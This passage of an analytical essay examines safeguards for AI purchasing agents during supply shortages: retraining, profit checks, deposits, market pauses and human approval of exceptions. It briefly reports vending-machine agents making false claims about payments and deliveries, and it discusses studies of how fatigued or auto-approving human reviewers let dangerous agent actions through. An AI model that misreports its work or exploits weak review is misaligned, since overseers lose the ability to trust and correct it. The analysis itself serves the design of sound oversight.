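The same team tested whether agents order better with more information. A central agent could see the whole supply chain and passed selected facts to the others, but made no decisions. Telling every agent that week's customer demand cut costs by 18 per cent for GPT-5 mini, 25 per cent for Llama 4 Maverick, 7 per cent for Qwen-3 4B and 38 per cent for GPT-4o mini. Adding five weeks of demand history and an analysis of its volatility increased GPT-4o mini's saving to 69 per cent, but the more advanced models did worse with the added information than with current demand alone.

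A company would therefore have to test which facts help its own model. It would also need its customers to share their sales figures, which understate demand in a shortage.

Another common remedy for an erratic model is to ask it the same question many times and take the most frequent answer. The researchers tried this with 10 and 100 answers per order, but costly extreme orders remained and the runs still differed widely. They conclude that the model lacks a stable ordering policy, so more answers repeat the same faulty reasoning. If its answers split evenly between ordering 8 cases and 20, chance determines which order is chosen, even with 100 answers, and that choice changes how much stock the firm has the following week. Voting also can't correct a mistake that most of the answers share, such as failing to count goods already on the way.

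Retraining worked much better. The team had Qwen-3 4B play groups of simulated games and scored its decisions by the costs that followed. The training method compares each score with the others in the group:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of rewards.

Each game's reward is the negative of its cost. Its advantage is how far that reward is above or below the group's average, measured in standard deviations. If four games cost 900, 1,000, 1,100 and 1,400, their advantages are about 1.1, 0.5, 0 and −1.6. Training then makes the decisions from the lower-cost games more likely. The retrained model's average cost in the standard game fell from 1,585 to 952, and the cost of its worst run fell from 2,847 to 1,353. No firm ordered 100 cases or more in any week, even without a cap.

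When the researchers instead trained a separate model for each firm on that firm's own costs, the chain did worse than with no training. They take this as evidence that agents need feedback from the whole system, but their best version of the successful training also scored each agent on its own costs. The clearer difference is that the successful training used a single shared model, which learned from all four positions in the chain. A software vendor could perhaps train such a model in a simulator without seeing any customer's accounts, but its customers would then have to use the same model.

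Neither kind of training covered rationing. Under proportional allocation, training an agent on its own company's costs could teach it to inflate its orders more consistently.

### A profit check before signing

A cap doesn't stop an agent from signing a bad contract within its budget. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* recommends that software check the expected profit of both sides before a deal binds, at least when the agents use weaker models. The paper doesn't test such a check, but in 29 of the 138 loss-making contracts in its main experiment, the seller had accepted less than its production cost, which a check could catch with simple arithmetic. The buyer's check is harder because it requires a sales forecast.

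The strongest models signed no such contracts when they negotiated with copies of themselves, but in 1,440 negotiations with other providers' strongest models they signed three, all with Qwen3-Max as the seller. A check takes so few resources that it seems worth keeping for these models too.

The check's benefits are limited, however, because loss-making contracts accounted for only 12 per cent of the joint gain that the agents missed in the main experiment, while poor terms in otherwise profitable deals accounted for 63 per cent. The check also depends on correctly recorded terms. In four contracts, GPT-4o-mini entered the price of a single unit as the total payment. A buyer's check would have passed such a contract because the recorded payment was so low, so the seller needs a check as well.

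In a shortage, a profit check can block purchases that a company should make. Suppose a pump sells for $400 and everything except the chip costs $250. The check would let the agent pay up to $150 for a chip. If the factory also owes its customer $80 for each late pump, a chip that prevents the delay is worth up to $230. A check that ignores the penalty would block a purchase at $180, even if no cheaper chip were available.

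The check can also approve too many orders. If the factory needs 400 chips and its agent orders 400 from each of three suppliers, every order looks profitable by itself. The check has to add up all open orders, including those the agent expects to cancel.

### Deposits and orders that buyers can't cancel

Suppliers can discourage surplus orders by making buyers pay for them. The simplified rationing game shows how large the payment has to be. Three buyers need 50 units each, a missing unit costs a buyer 3, and supply falls to 120 units with probability *s*. If a surplus unit costs *c*, each buyer orders

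80*s* / ((1 − *s*)*c*),

or 50 if the formula gives less than that. A deposit that the buyer loses when it cancels raises *c*.

| Chance of a shortage | Order if a surplus unit costs 1 | Order if it costs 3 | Surplus cost needed for honest orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80 | 50 | 1.6 |
| 75% | 240 | 80 | 4.8 |
| 90% | 720 | 240 | 14.4 |

When a shortage is almost certain, the buyer will rarely end up with a surplus, so the surplus cost has to be nearly five times the cost of a missing unit. Deposits therefore work best if the supplier introduces them early. The redesigned Trading Agent Competition is only weak evidence for deposits by themselves, because it combined a 10 per cent down payment with other changes.

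Deposits also favour buyers with cash. A 30 per cent deposit on 10,000 chips at $48 is $144,000, which a small ventilator maker may find harder to raise than a large toy maker. The supplier would receive fewer false orders, but also fewer genuine ones from companies that can't pay in advance.

A non-cancellable order goes further, because the buyer must accept and pay for everything the supplier delivers. This should discourage phantom orders only from buyers who expect prices to fall before delivery. If the contract price is $10 and brokers pay $100, other buyers can still over-order and resell the surplus at a large profit. A ban on resale would help if the supplier could detect violations.

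Non-cancellable orders also make an agent's mistakes more expensive. If an agent orders 10,000 chips instead of 1,000 and somebody notices within an hour, the company can normally cancel. A supplier could allow free cancellation for a day and wait until the day is over to buy materials. Some phantom orders would appear during that day, but the supplier would not build capacity for them.

### Proof of demand and past purchases

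A supplier can also ask what the goods are for, as the memory makers have begun to do. If the pump factory has customer orders for 400 pumps and each pump needs one chip, it can justify buying 400 chips, minus any it already has. The buyer then gains nothing by inflating its order unless it also falsifies the evidence. Agents could exchange records of orders and stock quickly, but the vending-machine agents often made false claims about payments and deliveries. The supplier should therefore rely on records that the buyer agent can't edit, such as orders signed by the final customers.

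Occasional audits could deter buyers from overstating their needs if the penalty is large. Suppose a buyer overstates its needs by 300 chips and would gain $90 on each, or $27,000 in total. If the supplier checks one claim in ten, the penalty has to exceed $270,000 to outweigh that gain. Losing future allocations might cost the buyer that much. But some honest buyers would have trouble proving their needs. A hospital can't show orders from next month's patients, and a factory that sells from stock has only a forecast. Buyers may also be reluctant to reveal their customers to a supplier that could sell to those customers directly.

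Past purchases are easier to verify, but buyers compete to improve their records. Cachon and Lariviere show that when goods are storable and capacity is so tight that the supplier sells out in every period, this competition leads retailers to sell too much in the slack period instead of saving stock for the busy one. Total profit falls, and the supplier doesn't benefit.

The rule can also lock out buyers with a poor record, because a dealer that receives few cars can't sell enough to earn more. Cachon and Lariviere mention a Dodge dealer in an Idaho town of 3,000 people that sold 4,000 trucks a year, while a dealer in Boise received about 720 vehicles. They treat the case as anecdotal, and the small-town dealer also priced aggressively and advertised widely.

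Allocating chips by past purchases works poorly when a change in need causes the shortage. If a ventilator maker bought 200 chips a month last year and now needs 600, it would be allotted only a third of what it needs. Car makers sometimes make exceptions for new dealers or for those that lost sales to floods and blizzards, and a chip supplier could do the same for makers of medical equipment. It could also count only purchases made before anyone expected the shortage, so that buyers could no longer increase their allotment by overbuying.

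### Pausing the market

If inflated orders get past these limits, a pause could stop buyers and sellers from reacting to one another. The Chicago exchange could impose one in 2010, but chip buyers have no shared exchange. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes systems where one organisation governs every agent, systems where several organisations have agreed on shared rules, and open environments with no central authority. The available controls depend on which of these applies.

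A sourcing platform could write pauses into its shared rules, but these would stop only the deals on its own system. The rest of the chip market is closer to an open environment. A single supplier could still pause its own sales, for example by having its seller agent stop confirming orders when a day's total reaches three times the usual amount. Buyers might then turn to a second supplier and push it over its limit too. Rival suppliers would need legal advice before agreeing to pause together, because this could look like an agreement to restrict supply.

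The trigger is also hard to choose. The memory chip that went from $8.70 to $48 in 11 months rose by about 17 per cent a month, or about 0.5 per cent a day if the rise was steady. The runaway textbook price on Amazon rose by 27 per cent a day. The textbook would have set off a trigger of 10 per cent a day immediately and the memory chip would not, which seems right because the memory shortage was real. But the same trigger would miss a false spiral of 1 per cent a day, which doubles the price in about 70 days.

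Volume triggers have the opposite problem, because they can pause honest orders, such as the pump factory's order for 800 extra chips when waits grew longer. A pause would give the supplier time to ask why, but it would also delay a customer that needed some of those chips urgently.

A supplier could collect orders for a day and then divide the goods by a published rule, instead of stopping sales. That would limit escalation to one round a day and give people time to look for duplicate orders. Collecting orders daily wouldn't remove the incentive to inflate them, so the supplier would still need an allocation rule that discourages it.

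### Human approval when exceptions multiply

The last safeguard is a person who approves exceptions. Suppose a reviewer can properly check 40 in an eight-hour day and normally receives 20. In a shortage, prices and delivery dates move outside the agent's limits, and the number rises to 400 a day.

Suppose also that 20 of the 400 are urgent orders that a production line needs to keep running, and another 40 are bad orders that the company should refuse. For the table, we assume that the reviewer makes no mistakes and that cases arrive in random order. Triage software finds three-quarters of the urgent orders and puts them first.

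| Policy | Urgent orders placed on the first day | Bad orders placed on the first day |
|---|---|---|
| Delay every order until someone reviews it | 2 | 0 |
| Refuse whatever nobody reviews that day | 2 | 0 |
| Triage, then refuse the rest | 15 | 0 |
| Triage, then approve the rest | 20 | 37 |

Delay and refusal have the same result on the first day, but delay also creates a queue. By that evening, 360 cases are waiting, which is nine days of work. After five days there are 1,800, and a new case would wait 45 working days. Refusal keeps the queue empty and lets the agent look elsewhere at once, but it turns away 18 urgent orders a day.

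Triage works much better if the software correctly identifies urgent cases. Ranking by order value would put the cheap but essential chip near the bottom. Ranking by days until a production line stops would be more useful, though it requires accurate stock records and delivery dates. The company could also group related cases. If 300 exceptions come from one supplier's longer delivery time, a manager could settle them with one decision, but a mistake would affect all 300 orders.

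The reviewer could instead try to check all 400, at 72 seconds each. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated reviewers who tire. In the model, a reviewer makes no mistakes up to a set number of cases, called the capacity. The chance of catching a dangerous case then falls by 2 percentage points with each further case, until it reaches 20 per cent. In a test with 125 actions by coding agents and a capacity of 25 cases, 57 per cent of the dangerous actions got through when the reviewer saw everything, compared with 42 per cent when the software sent the reviewer only the riskiest 64 per cent of actions.

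In the purchasing example, with a capacity of 40, the same curve implies that a reviewer who goes through all 400 exceptions catches about 13 of the 40 bad orders. If software selected 80 cases that included 30 of the bad orders, the reviewer would catch about 24. These figures depend on a fatigue curve that Turan assumed rather than measured. He also assumes that a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes, which is optimistic.

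Other evidence supports the concern about fatigue, though not the exact curve. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes how users who repeatedly approve an agent's requests stop paying close attention to them. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Perplexity and Anthropic told a US government consultation that this is a core weakness, and Microsoft argued that people should review only high-impact or uncertain actions. All three companies sell AI products and may prefer fewer interruptions, but they are also admitting a weakness in a safeguard their customers rely on.

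*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about coding agents and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched to automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't give enough information for a sensible decision. The requests showed the agent's command but not its effect on the user's files. A purchasing agent could make the same mistake by asking a manager to approve "400 chips at $48". The manager would learn more from being told that this is the third open order for chips for the same 400 pumps.

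These reports can't show how often review fails, because people rarely report when it works. Purchasing staff may also do better than programmers who approve hundreds of commands in a session, since purchasing staff know their suppliers and see fewer requests. But the hoarding in the Chinese supermarkets suggests that knowing the market doesn't always lead to better decisions.

### When caution loses the goods

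The main objection to caps and approvals is that a faster rival may take the goods. Suppose a factory's agent wants to buy 400 chips for $19,200. If one such order in ten is a mistake that wastes the whole amount, a perfect review saves $1,920 on average. If waiting a day for that review loses the chips one time in 20, and losing them stops a production line at a cost of $100,000, the delay costs $5,000 on average. The factory would therefore do better to let its agent buy immediately. A hospital has an even stronger reason to do so, because a missed delivery could endanger patients.

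This argument is convincing for a single company, but it applies to its rivals too. If every company removes its reviews, none gains a speed advantage and there are still too few chips. More mistaken and inflated orders would also reach the supplier, which would make the shortage look worse than it is.

Companies can avoid part of this problem by making decisions before a shortage. For each critical part, a manager could approve an emergency quantity and a maximum price that apply only when stock falls below a certain number of days' supply. At 40 cases a day, a reviewer could set the limits for 200 parts in a working week. The limits would need regular updates, since a maximum price set before the memory shortage would soon have been far too low.

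Suppliers can also reduce the advantage of ordering quickly. If a supplier collects orders for a day before dividing its stock, a hospital that needs four hours to approve an order doesn't lose out to a toy maker whose agent takes 80 seconds. The supplier gives up little, because in a severe shortage it will sell everything anyway. But this wouldn't help buyers who have to turn to brokers, who usually sell to whoever pays first.
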